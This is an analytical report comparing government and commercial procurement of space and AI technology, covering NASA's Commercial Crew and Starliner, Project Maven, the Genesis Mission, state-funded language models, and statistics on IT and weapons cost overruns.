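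Having two suppliers did not always guarantee a delivery. An Orbital rocket exploded in October 2014 and a SpaceX rocket broke up in June 2015, so for several months neither company could fly. The crew stayed aboard the International Space Station because Russian and Japanese ships were still bringing supplies. NASA could accept such accidents with cargo in exchange for cheaper flights, but flights carrying astronauts needed stricter rules.

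### Commercial Crew

In September 2014 NASA awarded Boeing up to $4.2 billion and SpaceX up to $2.6 billion to carry crews to the International Space Station. Each contract covered development, a crewed test flight and up to six regular missions, which NASA hoped would begin in 2017. The companies chose their own designs, but NASA wrote the safety requirements. Its engineers had to review the evidence that each spacecraft met them and certify it before it could enter regular service.

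The program never set an official cost or schedule baseline, according to GAO's *NASA* (2026), so its performance can only be judged against the 2014 prices and the 2017 target. Both companies missed the target. In the program's early years, Congress had given it much less than NASA asked for, and in April 2019 a SpaceX capsule exploded during a ground test. SpaceX launched two NASA astronauts to the station on May 30, 2020. By late September 2026, NASA was preparing its thirteenth regular crew for a Dragon flight.

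NASA's inspector general estimated in 2019 that a seat would cost about $55 million on Dragon and $90 million on Boeing's capsule, Starliner. NASA's last seats on Russia's Soyuz cost about as much as Starliner's. Dragon's price has since risen. In 2022 NASA bought five more four-seat flights for about $1.4 billion, or roughly $70 million a seat.

A fixed price gives a buyer less protection when the buyer can't accept a delay. The 2019 audit found that NASA had agreed to pay Boeing $287 million more than its fixed price, largely because NASA feared a gap between flights, and had not given SpaceX a chance to propose a cheaper solution.

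### Starliner

Starliner's first test flight, in December 2019, carried no crew and never reached the station. Its clock was wrong by 11 hours, so the capsule fired its thrusters at the wrong time and used too much fuel. Engineers then found another software error that might have made two parts of the spacecraft collide after separating. Boeing had tested the software in pieces instead of simulating the whole mission. NASA's program manager later admitted that the agency had watched SpaceX's software more closely because SpaceX worked in less familiar ways.

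Boeing paid to repeat the flight, which succeeded in 2022. On June 5, 2024, Starliner launched with astronauts Butch Wilmore and Suni Williams for a mission of eight to 14 days. As it approached the station, five thrusters stopped working and the capsule could no longer fully control its movement. The crew and flight controllers recovered four of the five thrusters, and the capsule docked.

Overheating likely caused Starliner's thruster problems, according to Emily B (2026) in *Starliner to Return to Flight by January, Fly Crew in 2028*. Seals inside the thrusters' valves swelled and obstructed the flow of propellant, and some of the oxidizer turned to vapor before it reached the combustion chamber. Pressure in the chamber went outside the limits set in the software, which then stopped using the thrusters. Starliner also leaked helium because long exposure to propellant had degraded other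 seals.

NASA decided not to risk bringing the crew, Wilmore and Williams, home in Boeing's Starliner. The empty capsule landed after 93 days (Military Aerospace, *NASA, Boeing address findings from Starliner crewed flight test investigation*, 2026). The two astronauts stayed on the station for 286 days (Kovac, *NASA looks ahead to Boeing Starliner tests*, 2026) and returned on a SpaceX Dragon.

In February 2026 NASA released a 311-page investigation of Boeing's crewed Starliner test flight and classified the flight as a Type A mishap, its most serious category (Michigan Public, 2026). Exterra JSC's *Report on Starliner Crewed Flight Test Investigation Released* lists the causes as "hardware failures, qualification gaps, leadership missteps, and cultural breakdowns." The investigators also faulted how NASA oversaw the program (Wattles, *NASA designates botched Boeing Starliner test flight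 a ‘Type A mishap’*). NASA's engineers had the expertise and the authority to stop the flight, so the case shows that in-house capability can fail too.

By the end of 2024 Boeing had lost about $2 billion on Starliner. Under a cost-plus contract, taxpayers would have paid most of that. The failure has still hurt taxpayers, because it has left NASA with only one American supplier of crew flights, SpaceX, since 2020. In May 2026 NASA justified buying up to six more of SpaceX's Dragon missions without competition, and it ordered three of them.

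### What Falcon 9 would have cost NASA

Supporters of fixed prices often say that SpaceX built its Falcon 9 rocket for a tenth of what NASA would have spent. The claim comes from estimates in NASA's *Falcon 9 Launch Vehicle NAFCOM Cost Estimates* (2011). NAFCOM is a computer model that predicts the cost of a spacecraft or rocket from its weight, its design and assumptions about how the developer works. The figures below are in 2010 dollars:

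| Estimate | Traditional NASA approach | More commercial approach |
|---|---|---|
| First version, with one flight vehicle | $3,977 million | $1,695 million |
| Revised version, with two test vehicles | $1,383 million | $443 million |

SpaceX spent just over $300 million developing the rocket, according to *Statement on Launch Costs from SpaceX CEO Elon Musk*. The figure is the company's own, but NASA checked and accepted it.

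The $300 million SpaceX spent developing Falcon 9 is often compared with NASA's estimate of almost $4 billion for developing it the traditional way. NASA's staff made that estimate before they visited SpaceX, and they had some of the design wrong. For instance, they didn't realize how much Falcon 9 borrowed from Falcon 1, which had cost about $90 million to develop. Correcting the inputs cut the traditional estimate by nearly two-thirds, even though the new version included the cost of an extra test vehicle.

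The revised comparison also overstates the savings from fixed prices. Its $1,383 million estimate for the traditional approach includes $483 million for the contractor's fee, program support and a reserve for surprises, but its $443 million estimate for the commercial approach leaves these out. Without them, the traditional approach costs $900 million, about twice as much as the commercial one instead of three times.

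The remaining difference comes largely from assumptions that NASA's staff entered into the model. For the fixed-price case, they assumed no government oversight, stable requirements, an efficient team and lean management. For the cost-plus case, they assumed the opposite. The model could therefore calculate how much an efficient team would save, but it couldn't show that a fixed price makes a team efficient. The assumption of no oversight also didn't fit Commercial Crew.

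Without the test vehicles, the revised fixed-price estimate is $300 million, almost exactly what SpaceX reported. NASA's staff already knew what SpaceX had spent when they revised the inputs, so the match isn't independent confirmation.

SpaceX built a good rocket very cheaply. Its explanation, which is plausible, is that it employed fewer people than a traditional program and made most parts itself. It estimated that outside suppliers would charge $3 to $5 for each dollar of work, once they added overhead and profit. How much NASA would have spent on the same rocket is much less certain.

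### Where the programs stand in late 2026

In April 2026 SLS sent four astronauts around the Moon and back on Artemis II, its first crewed flight. That February NASA had decided to keep the rocket close to its original form instead of switching to the more powerful version. The Space Review reported that Jared Isaacman, who runs the agency, blamed design changes for worsening the low flight rate and said he did not want to turn every rocket into "a work of art."

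NASA now plans to replace the rocket's current upper stage with a simpler stage than the canceled one and to fly about once a year after 2028 (NASA, 2026). Artemis III will practice docking with commercial lunar landers in Earth orbit. Aerospace America's *NASA eyeing year-end tanking test and summer 2027 launch for Artemis III* (2026) describes the mission as on track for mid-2027. The first landing would follow in 2028. NASA won't choose between the SpaceX and Blue Origin landers until tests show which is better, according to CBS News' *NASA says Artemis program adjustments improve shot at 2028 moon landing* (2026).

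The White House had wanted to retire SLS and Orion after Artemis III. But Congress, which had specified the program's parts when it began, made it hard to end by providing $4.1 billion in July 2025 for rockets for the two missions after that.

Starliner should fly again around January 2027, carrying only cargo. Its next crewed flight is due in mid-2028, 14 years after Boeing won the contract. In November 2025 NASA made two of Boeing's six regular missions optional, and in September 2026 it restored the option of flying them later. Emily B notes that SpaceX reportedly plans to retire Dragon by 2030 and expects the two capsules to take over from each other only three times before then. If so, NASA would have two working suppliers for about two years, then depend on Boeing. SpaceX owns Dragon, so it can stop flying the capsule even if NASA wants to keep using it.

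### How fair the comparison is

Commercial Crew's two original contracts totaled $6.8 billion, less than the cost of two SLS launches. But flying to the Moon is much harder than flying to the space station. A capsule returning from the Moon hits the atmosphere at about 11 kilometers per second, compared with roughly 7.8 from low orbit, so its heat shield must handle about twice as much energy per kilogram. No commercial rocket available in 2010 could have sent Orion to the Moon.

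Europa Clipper, a probe to one of Jupiter's moons, allows a more direct comparison between SLS and a commercial rocket. Congress required NASA to launch it on SLS, then dropped the requirement. NASA bought a launch on SpaceX's Falcon Heavy for $178 million, and estimates of the saving ranged from $700 million to $2 billion. The probe left in October 2024 and will take five and a half years to arrive, while SLS could have delivered it in under three. For a mission with no crew, the cheaper, slower trip was better value.

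Boeing's record also makes it hard to give the fixed price all the credit. Boeing built the core of SLS under a cost-plus contract and Starliner under a fixed-price one, and it was years late on both. In 2025 NASA rated Boeing's work on the canceled upper stage "unsatisfactory." The type of contract determined whether NASA or Boeing paid for Boeing's mistakes, but it didn't prevent them. SpaceX may have been a better company. It has never built a comparable crew capsule under a cost-plus contract, so nobody can check whether it would have done as well.

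SpaceX also had money and customers that few government suppliers do. NASA paid slightly less than half the cost of developing SpaceX's cargo system, and private investors and the company's other revenue covered most of the rest. SpaceX could accept this split because it also expected to sell Falcon 9 launches to satellite operators. SLS has no customer except NASA. A company asked to build something that only one government wants has less reason to invest its own money and will probably demand a much higher fixed price.

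Commercial Crew was a government technology program, although the government did less of the building, and SpaceX's success depended on the government as well as on private money. NASA gave SpaceX a cargo contract when the company might otherwise have failed. NASA engineers also reviewed Dragon's design and shared decades of experience, and Dragon's heat shield uses a version of a material that NASA invented.

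NASA has since bought other new technology at fixed prices, with mixed results. SpaceX's lunar lander contract has grown by only 6 percent and Blue Origin's by less than 1 percent, according to New Space Economy. Exterra JSC's *Auditors Flag Cost Overruns, Safety Gaps in NASA’s Moon Lander Programs* reports that the inspector general's office credited the contracts with controlling costs. But neither lander has carried anyone yet, so this shows only that NASA has limited what it pays.

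Spacesuit development has gone less well. Exterra JSC's *NASA OIG* counts four failed attempts to develop new suits since 2007. In 2022 NASA awarded Axiom Space and Collins Aerospace fixed-price contracts worth up to $3.1 billion in total. The schedules were unrealistic from the start, and Collins withdrew in 2024, leaving NASA with one supplier.

Fixed-price contracts worked worst where NASA hadn't decided what it wanted. In 2019 it chose Northrop Grumman, without competition, to build living quarters for a small station orbiting the Moon. Two years later NASA set a fixed price, for a total value of $1.3 billion, and aimed for a launch date that it estimated it had less than a 1 percent chance of meeting. By then it had already changed a major requirement by deciding to launch the module attached to another one, which raised doubts about whether any commercial rocket could lift both. In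 September 2024 NASA replaced the fixed price with a cost-plus contract worth $1.8 billion, saying fixed prices were hard to use for a development project. NASA stopped work in April 2026, after a subcontractor had found corrosion throughout the module's main structure.

Commercial Crew had a stable task, two competitors and a buyer, NASA, with enough engineers to check their work. That engineering capacity is now at risk. In *Comments By NASA Administrator Jared Isaacman On 23 October 2026*, Isaacman (2026) promised that NASA would "not outsource our expertise." But GAO reports that NASA lost about 4,000 civil servants in 2025, nearly 22 percent of the total, and that this has affected 25 of its 36 major projects. Isaacman plans to hire again, although the White House has proposed cutting NASA's funding by more than 20 percent.

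## Government AI programs, 2017–2026

NASA could buy seats from SpaceX partly because the company expected to sell its rocket to other customers. The US government has mostly acquired modern AI in the same way. Its two best-known programs, the Pentagon's Project Maven and the Energy Department's Genesis Mission, depend heavily on software and models from private companies. Maven has more than 100,000 users, while Genesis is only a year old and has not yet been shown to speed up research. Other countries have paid for their own language models, but those models haven't kept up with the best commercial ones.

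### Project Maven

In 2017 the Pentagon had far more drone video than its analysts could watch, so it started Project Maven to have software review the video first. The software labels vehicles, people and buildings, and an analyst checks the labels. To illustrate the problem, CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* notes that one analyst would have needed 85 years to review a single day of images from the commercial satellite company Maxar in 2022.

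Google, an early supplier, withdrew in 2018 after its employees protested against working on military AI. Palantir, a data software company, became the main supplier and built the Maven Smart System, which puts drone video, radar, satellite images and intelligence reports on one map. A user can select a target that the software has found, compare the aircraft or missiles that could reach it, and order the strike. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief, said the same job used to take eight or nine systems, with people moving detections between them by hand.

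The Maven Smart System had about 20,000 users in May 2025. That month the Pentagon raised the limit on Palantir's contract by $795 million because the Pentagon expected demand to grow (DefenseScoop, 2025). The system had more than 100,000 users by September 2026, according to *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026). The number of users therefore doubled about every seven months, slightly slower than the six months Palantir claims. Few of the programs described so far won over their intended users so quickly.

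The best evidence that Maven saves work comes from Army exercises in 2023 and 2024, in which about 20 people using the system matched the performance of a targeting team of more than 2,000 from the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Maven doesn't account for all of that hundredfold reduction, because an exercise is easier than a war and sensors and networks had improved for twenty years, but even a modest share of it is a large saving.

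In 2026 the United States used Maven to help strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of its war with Iran, ten times what was possible before, according to CSIS. These figures measure speed, but not how many of the targets were the right ones. Faster software also gives people less time to catch mistakes.

Drew Cukor, the retired Marine colonel who first ran Maven, writes in *I helped build the Pentagon's AI transformation* (Cukor, 2026) that the program succeeded because senior leaders fought for it, the military replaced old ways of working instead of adding AI to them, and it was judged only by what troops could do with it. He now runs a company that sells this kind of change to businesses, so he has a reason to credit management over technology. Soldiers also tried Maven in repeated exercises while Palantir was still developing it, an advantage that OCX, the failed GPS control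 software, lacked.

Despite its popularity, Maven took nine years to become a "program of record," with its own place in the Pentagon's long-term budget. Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg ordered the change in March 2026 to give Maven stable funding, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven* (2026).

### A dispute with a supplier

Maven's newer features use a large language model to answer questions, look for patterns in thousands of detections and suggest what to do next. These features relied on Anthropic's Claude because Anthropic was the first frontier AI company to put its models on classified networks.

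In early 2026 the Pentagon wanted a new contract that allowed "any lawful use" of Claude. Anthropic refused to drop terms restricting Claude's use for mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous lethal weapons. The Pentagon then labeled the company a supply chain risk, which requires Pentagon vendors to remove Claude from products they use in Pentagon work. President Trump also ordered all federal agencies to stop using Claude within six months. Anthropic challenged the label in court.

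Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, admitted that the department had been "single-threaded on one vendor" and couldn't simply switch to another model, because connecting one to classified systems takes a lot of work. SpaceX, OpenAI and Google have since agreed to supply models for classified networks, eight years after Google withdrew from Maven.

Supporters of a state frontier lab could cite this dispute, since a government that owns a model doesn't have to negotiate over its use. But the Pentagon could have avoided much of the trouble by connecting a second company's model earlier. It also found three willing suppliers within months, which suggests that competition among companies gives the government a fair amount of bargaining power.

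### The Pentagon's AI offices

Responsibility for Maven has moved repeatedly. The program began under the Pentagon's intelligence chief. In 2022 the department split it between the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which took the image analysis, and the new Chief Digital and AI Office, which paid for the Smart System's licenses. An official complained in Demarest's *Pentagon's Project Maven transition stymied by Congress* (2022) that Congress had held up the transfer. In a 2026 memo, Feinberg gave the AI office full oversight of the Smart System and asked for options for moving it again.

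The Pentagon's AI office has changed as often as Maven's owners have. The Pentagon set up the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center in 2018, then merged it with other digital teams in 2022 to form the Chief Digital and AI Office. In 2025 it placed that office under its research and engineering chief, and the office has had at least four leaders in under five years. In November 2026 the Pentagon renamed it the Super Intelligence Office, with a new logo and web address, according to Newsroom America. *Questions about DOD's frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand* (Vincent, 2026) reports that experts asked the office to publish more about its work, as it had under its old name.

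These moves must have caused delays, but Maven grew through all of them, probably because Palantir's engineers and the commands using the software kept working regardless of who was in charge. Maven is part of a larger plan to connect the sensors and weapons of all the services. The Pentagon couldn't leave the management of that plan to a supplier, and it did worse there. GAO found in April 2025 that the Pentagon had no framework to guide the plan and wasn't tracking progress toward concrete goals.

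### The Genesis Mission

President Trump launched the Genesis Mission in November 2025 with an executive order comparing it to the Manhattan Project. Its goal is to double the productivity of American research within ten years, which would require growth of about 7 percent a year. The White House's *Trump Administration Announces More Than $5 Billion for the Genesis Mission* (2026) instead describes the goal as doubling research "output," which a country can do by spending twice as much, without making any scientist more productive.

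IFP, a think tank that broadly supports Genesis, points out that the Manhattan Project had one goal while Genesis started with 26. Genesis's goals range from fusion energy to digitizing old nuclear records, and most come from work the national laboratories were already doing. Some have clear targets, such as building nuclear reactors twice as fast and cutting their operating costs by more than half. IFP wants the Energy Department to choose fewer goals and set a numerical target for each.

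The sums that officials quote for Genesis are hard to add together:

| Amount | Source | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| $320 million | Energy Department, December 2025 | First awards, largely to national laboratories |
| About $409 million | Energy Department, July and October 2026 | Awards to research teams |
| More than $5 billion | More than 15 federal agencies | Research awards, funding opportunities, data and facilities |
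| About $2.5 billion | Companies | Mostly computing, credits and access to models |

The Department of Energy chose 278 teams in July and brought the first-year total to 297 projects in October, when it announced $159 million for larger teams, according to *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards* (2026). The two rounds average roughly $1.4 million per project, which is normal for a research grant but very small compared with the cost of training a frontier model.

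The White House didn't say how much of the $5 billion was new. If much of it was already in the agencies' budgets, the commitment is smaller than it sounds. Zhang (2025) noted in *Genesis Mission Starting to Take Shape* that the executive order committed no money, and IFP found that most of the Energy Department's early awards came out of its regular budget.

Company contributions grew from more than $800 million in July, by the Department of Energy's count (2026), to $2.4 billion in October. According to *Tech sector pours $2.4B in AI tools, compute credits* (Wilkinson, 2026), Nvidia pledged $1 billion of this, AMD $500 million and OpenAI $200 million. Credits usually cost companies less to provide than their list price, so the true value of these gifts may be lower. In return, the companies get access to the department's data and expertise, and thousands of scientists get used to their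 products.

### What Congress would pay for

The administration requested $1.2 billion in fiscal 2027 for a new Energy Department office for AI and quantum computing, which would support Genesis. It proposed taking the money from the department's Office of Science, according to the House Science Committee's *An Overview of the Department of Energy's Fiscal Year 2027 Budget Request* (2026). The proposal would have cut the budget for biological and environmental research by more than half.

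The House gave the new office no funding and gave the Office of Science $8.53 billion, slightly more than the year before. According to AGU (2026), House appropriators said they supported Genesis but wanted more detail about its costs and infrastructure needs. The Senate's draft bill also rejected the request, though it would allow up to $467.8 million for Genesis work in three existing offices. In early December, Congress had not yet agreed on a final figure, and the department was operating on temporary funding due to expire on December 11.

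Congress therefore objected less to AI for science than to how the administration wanted to fund it. In *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In* (Zhang, 2026), Darío Gil, who directs Genesis, disputes reports that his office is diverting research money to the program. But he admits that money is limiting it. In *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funking* (Wilkinson, 2026), he says that Genesis will take a decade and can't succeed at the intended scale unless Congress makes it "their own." Apollo got its money early, but officials have to argue for most of Genesis's funding every year.

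### Whose models Genesis uses

In July 2026, after several delays, the Energy Department showed a prerecorded demonstration of the Genesis platform. A scientist logs in once, picks a model from a "Model Access Gateway," and starts working without waiting for a purchase to go through. The platform also offers supercomputers, laboratory data and software agents that run simulations. The single login, which had to work across many institutions, was one of the hardest parts and took months of technical and administrative work, according to FedScoop's *Energy Department demos Genesis Mission platform* (2026).

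This is useful work that companies had little reason to do themselves. But companies own the frontier models behind the gateway. The Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces Collaboration Agreements with 24 Organizations* (2025) lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI among the signatories of the first cooperation agreements. The start-up Reflection AI is to supply openly available models to the national laboratories, according to Axios' *Reflection AI to power Genesis Mission* (2026).

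Even the model named after the program comes from a company. In August 2026 the Department of Energy (2026) announced Genesis-Science-1, an open-weight model, which anyone can download and adapt. According to Arcee AI's *Announcing Genesis-Science-1, an Open-Weight Model for Scientific Research* (2026), Arcee leads the development and government scientists contribute expertise.

The Department of Energy owned the world's three fastest publicly ranked supercomputers in November 2025, but it doesn't train its own frontier model. Companies have spent more than $100 billion on AI data centers, far more than the department can. The Institute for Progress suggests that the department concentrate on what companies lack, such as data from particle accelerators and classified research, and be selective about building new models.

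### Language models built with state backing

Some governments paid for their own models. The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, which the city and national governments support, announced its Wu Dao 2.0 model in June 2021. It had 1.75 trillion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), ten times as many as OpenAI's GPT-3. The academy said the model beat the best published results on nine tests.

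Comparing parameter counts with GPT-3 overstated Wu Dao's advantage, because Wu Dao used only some of its parameters for any given word, while GPT-3 used all of them. Few outsiders could try the full model, and it never became a widely used product. By 2023 the academy was releasing much smaller models. As with Japan's Fifth Generation project, the people who worked on Wu Dao probably mattered more than the model itself. China's strongest models now come from companies, including Zhipu AI, which Wu Dao's leader, Tang Jie, helped found.

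The Technology Innovation Institute, a research center funded by Abu Dhabi's government, did better. Its Falcon 180B model, released in September 2023, was briefly the best open model on a popular public ranking. It scored about 70 percent on a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects, the same as OpenAI's GPT-3.5 from the year before. GPT-4, then six months old, scored 86 percent. The institute trained Falcon on computers rented from Amazon, so it still depended on an American company. Its next models were much smaller, with 11 billion parameters in 2024 and at most 34 billion in 2025.

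In Switzerland, two public universities and the national supercomputing center released Apertus, an open language model, in September 2025. It performed about as well on general language tests as an open model that Meta had released 14 months earlier, but it was weaker at mathematics and programming than the best open models at the time. It also couldn't work through hard problems at length before answering, as leading commercial models had done for about a year.

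A rough calculation shows how small these efforts were. Training a model of this kind takes about six arithmetic operations per parameter for each token, or word fragment, in the training data:

- Falcon 180B: 6 × 180 billion parameters × 3.5 trillion tokens ≈ 3.8 × 10²⁴ operations
- Apertus 70B: 6 × 70 billion parameters × 15 trillion tokens ≈ 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations

The research group Epoch AI estimates that training GPT-4 took about 2.1 × 10²⁵ floating-point operations. Apertus therefore used less than a third of the computing that OpenAI had used three years earlier, and companies had since moved far beyond GPT-4.

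None of these three models comes close to the best models of late 2026, all of which come from private companies. Apertus still met its developers' goals. They covered more than 1,000 languages, respected website owners' opt-outs from AI training, and let anyone inspect the training data and code, while most commercial developers release neither. Falcon and Wu Dao are better evidence about competing at the frontier, because their sponsors boasted about their rank. Both got near the frontier once, then fell back as companies kept increasing their spending and the two institutes didn't.

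### Pay and hiring

Government AI programs struggle to compete for staff as well as to fund computers. Salaries on the main US federal pay scale stop at about $197,000 in 2026, while OpenAI's stock awards alone averaged roughly $1.5 million per employee in 2025, according to the Wall Street Journal. Agencies can pay more in special cases, but they rarely do, and none of these exceptions comes close to closing the gap.

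Federal hiring is also slow, averaging 101 days in fiscal 2023 against a target of 80. A top-secret clearance took about another eight months in early 2025. If a frontier model stays competitive for six months, a researcher who waited for both could miss nearly two generations of models before starting top-secret work.

The government has shown it can recruit faster when it tries. In October 2023, President Biden ordered a hiring effort that brought in more than 250 AI specialists within about a year. Many of them lost their jobs in early 2025, when the Trump administration dismissed recent hires, who had less legal protection. That December the same administration announced the US Tech Force, a plan to hire about 1,000 technologists for two-year terms at salaries of roughly $150,000 to $200,000. Short terms suit people who want to return to industry, but a lab that loses its staff every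 two years would have the same problem Japan's ICOT had with researchers on loan.

In June 2025 the Army tried part-time service instead, commissioning four senior technology figures, including executives from Palantir, Meta and OpenAI, as lieutenant colonels in its Reserve. This gets the Army advice it could not afford to buy, though some of the officers work for companies that sell to the Pentagon.

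### Britain's AI Security Institute

Britain is the best example of a government hiring AI specialists quickly. In 2023 it set up a taskforce with £100 million to study the risks of frontier AI, and put Ian Hogarth, a technology investor, in charge. At first the responsible department had one full-time frontier AI researcher. Within months Hogarth had recruited people from leading companies and universities, and the taskforce became the AI Safety Institute that November. By 2025, when ministers renamed it the AI Security Institute, it had more than 100 technical staff and had tested new models from Anthropic and OpenAI before their release.

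The institute advertised technical salaries of up to about £145,000, with special allowances on top of normal civil-service pay. This was a lot for a British official, but at the exchange rates of the time it was less than the top of the American federal scale. So the American pay cap can't be the whole reason that federal agencies struggle. Hogarth also had the prime minister's support, permission to hire quickly, and work that researchers couldn't easily do elsewhere. Being in London helped too, since Google DeepMind and several strong universities had already drawn many AI researchers there.

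But the institute tests models that companies have built, and the companies grant it access voluntarily. A hundred good people can do much of that testing. OpenAI, which builds models, had about 4,000 employees in late 2025, and nobody has shown that a government could recruit on that scale at a fraction of the market wage.

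## Are government projects worse than private ones? What the statistics show

Companies have software disasters too. *Why Your IT Project May Be Riskier than You Think* (Flyvbjerg and Budzier, 2011) describes one at Levi Strauss. In 2003 the clothing company began replacing its patchwork of national computer systems, with a proposed budget of less than $5 million. When its American operations switched to the new system in 2008, it couldn't fill orders and had to close its three US distribution centers for a week. It took a $192.5 million charge against its earnings.

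Levi Strauss, the Virtual Case File and OCX are each a single case. Finding out whether governments do worse than companies requires data on many projects from both, including routine ones that get little attention.

### Typical projects and average projects

Suppose ten projects have equal budgets, and nine go 10 percent over while the tenth goes 400 percent over. The median overrun is 10 percent and the mean is 49 percent. Someone running one of these projects will probably see a small overrun, but funding all ten takes 49 percent more money than planned.

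A minority of IT projects accounts for the average cost overrun. Bent Flyvbjerg and Alexander Budzier of Oxford University compared the budgets and final costs of 1,471 IT projects, which cost $167 million on average. The mean overrun was 27 percent, but a sixth of the projects had overruns averaging 200 percent. Those projects add about 33 percentage points to the mean, so the other five-sixths must have finished slightly under budget on average.

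*Overspend?* (Budzier and Flyvbjerg, 2012) examined 1,355 public-sector projects. The two samples probably share most of their projects, since 92 percent of the earlier one came from public agencies. The typical project had no cost overrun and took 24 percent longer than planned. But 18 percent of projects went more than 25 percent over budget, and the median cost overrun among these was 130 percent.

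A median of zero makes the agencies look better than they were. Half the projects had lost funding in the previous four years, with cuts averaging 75 percent. A project that loses most of its money and delivers very little can still count as under budget.

The largest study, *The Empirical Reality of IT Project Cost Overruns* (Flyvbjerg, Budzier and colleagues, 2022), covers 5,392 projects completed between 2002 and 2014. About half came from US federal agencies, through freedom of information requests, and the rest came from companies. For the 4,677 with usable figures, the median project cost what its planners had estimated, while the mean cost was 80 percent above the estimate. The largest proportional overrun was on a software job budgeted at $1,500 that cost $425,000.

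*Rethinking Digitalization and Climate* (2024) cites a book by Flyvbjerg and Gardner, which reports that almost one in five digital projects went at least 50 percent over budget, and that the average overrun among those was 447 percent. If the share was 18 percent, these projects alone would add 80 percentage points to the average overrun across all projects, equal to the entire average overrun in the 2022 study.

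The worst overruns roughly follow a power law, a pattern in which extreme values become rarer only slowly. Among projects that cost more than twice their estimates, the share costing more than *x* times the estimate is about (*x*/2)^−1.3. Of 100 such projects, about 41 would cost more than four times the estimate and about five more than 20 times. If overruns followed a bell curve, ones that large would be practically impossible.

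This makes averages unreliable, because one new disaster can change them a lot. The curve that fits most of the large overruns still has a finite average, and only the most extreme part of the data suggests otherwise, so it is too strong to say of the whole sample, as Flyvbjerg and colleagues do, that the average overrun for IT projects "does not exist."

### Why a few projects go so wrong

The 2022 study's explanation is that the parts of an IT system depend on one another, so trouble in one part spreads. Levi Strauss had this problem when Walmart, a major customer, required the new system to connect with its own.

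To test the idea, Flyvbjerg and colleagues simulated a project with 300 components. About half had no connections to others, most of the rest had a few, one had 25 and another had 75. In each run, a random component overran by a random amount, up to 280 times its planned cost, and the components that depended on it overran by the same amount. After 5,000 runs, the projects' total costs also followed a power law.

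The simulation shows that connections could produce the pattern, not that they did. In the model, a single component could become 280 times more expensive, the whole overrun passed along every connection, and managers couldn't step in. Nobody checked whether the real projects that overran most had the most connections.

In Budzier and Flyvbjerg's public-sector sample, projects whose staff described them as unique were three times as likely to become extreme cases, which suggests that novelty, or at least the belief that a project is novel, raises the risk. But about a quarter of projects using standard software went badly over budget, compared with 18 percent of those using custom software. Standard software evidently still has to be fitted to the organization.

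### Cost growth in weapons

The longest record of government cost growth covers American weapons, because the Pentagon has reported on its largest programs since the 1960s. RAND found that completed programs cost an average of 46 percent more than estimated at milestone B, when the Pentagon approves development (RAND brief, reprinted by DefenceTalk as *Is Weapon System Cost Growth Increasing?*, 2007). *Is Weapon System Cost Growth Increasing?* (Younossi, Arena and colleagues, 2007) found that growth in development costs had not fallen significantly over three decades, despite many reforms.

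RAND adjusts its figures for changes in the number of units. *Schedule and Cost Estimations Through the Decades* (Jones, White and colleagues, 2023) gives an example of why this matters. The Air Force planned to modernize 519 C-130 transport planes for $7.26 million each but reported buying only nine upgrades, at $255.18 million each. The total fell from about $3.8 billion to $2.3 billion, so comparing total costs would put the program 39 percent under budget. The 35-fold rise in cost per plane is also misleading, because much of the money would have gone into development, which costs about the same for nine planes as for 519.

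Larger orders distort the record in the other direction. The Navy first planned 14 Arleigh Burke destroyers and later raised the number to 95, which greatly increased the total cost but is not evidence of bad management. The Institute for Defense Analyses, which does research for the Pentagon, therefore adjusts the final cost per unit to the quantity in the original plan.

RAND's *Sources of Weapon System Cost Growth* examined 35 programs and included the effect of quantity changes, which were a major cause of cost growth. It attributed more than two-thirds of the growth to government decisions, mostly to change the quantity, the requirements or the schedule. Contractors can't be blamed for those decisions, some of which were surely sensible.

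Jones and colleagues extended the record to programs that began in the 2010s. Their figures include completed and continuing programs. They left out the destroyers when measuring total cost and the C-130 upgrade when measuring unit cost:

| Decade development began | Total cost growth, mean | Total cost growth, median | Unit cost growth, mean | Unit cost growth, median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1970s | 183% | 44% | 55% | 36% |
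| 1980s | 54% | −2% | 139% | 10% |
| 1990s | 66% | 26% | 115% | 26% |
| 2000s | 33% | 12% | 17% | 11% |
| 2010s | 14% | 2% | 1% | 2% |

The means are mostly well above the medians, as with IT projects. The spread of total cost growth has narrowed every decade, possibly because the Pentagon's estimators have improved. But nearly all the programs from the 2010s are unfinished and have had less time to go wrong, and the sample excludes 26 programs the Pentagon canceled.

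A higher starting estimate can also lower cost growth. Cost growth fell after the Pentagon's Packard reforms, but weapons did not necessarily become cheaper. The Institute for Defense Analyses concluded that the drop was probably due mainly to more realistic starting estimates.

A few huge programs account for most of the cost growth here too. *Air Force Major Defense Acquisition Program Cost Growth* (Leonard and Wallace, 2014) found extreme growth in three space programs, and by far the largest growth in dollars in the Air Force's version of the F-35. Those four programs made up 95 percent of the cost growth in the Air Force's continuing programs, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *F-35, Space Programs Drive Air Force Programs’ Cost Growth*. RAND's *Program Characteristics That Contribute to Cost Growth* compared six programs with extreme cost growth to four with little, and found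 that the six tended to be much larger and more complex.

The weapons data show that the Pentagon underestimates costs, but they can't show that a company would do better. No company develops a stealth fighter for its own use, and companies do most of the work on the Pentagon's stealth fighters.

### The Standish surveys

Claims that about 70 percent of IT projects fail usually go back to the Standish Group, an American research firm that published its first CHAOS report in 1994. Standish calls a project "successful" if it finishes on time and on budget with all its planned features. A "challenged" project finishes but misses at least one of those targets, and a "failed" project never goes into use. Dominguez's table of the results lists 16 percent of projects as successful in 1994, 53 percent as challenged and 31 percent as failed. By 2009 the shares were 32, 44 and 24 percent.

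Challenged and failed projects together made up 84 percent of the total in 1994 and 68 percent in 2009. But many challenged projects are useful. GPS, for example, would count as challenged because it became fully operational about a decade late.

*The Rise and Fall of the Chaos Report Figures* (Eveleens and Verhoef, 2010) criticizes Standish's definitions because they measure only how well people predicted a project's cost, time and features, and penalize errors in one direction only. If a project costs $10.1 million, it is "challenged" if its manager estimated $10 million but "successful" if the manager estimated $20 million, although the second estimate is far worse. Managers can therefore improve their scores by padding their budgets.

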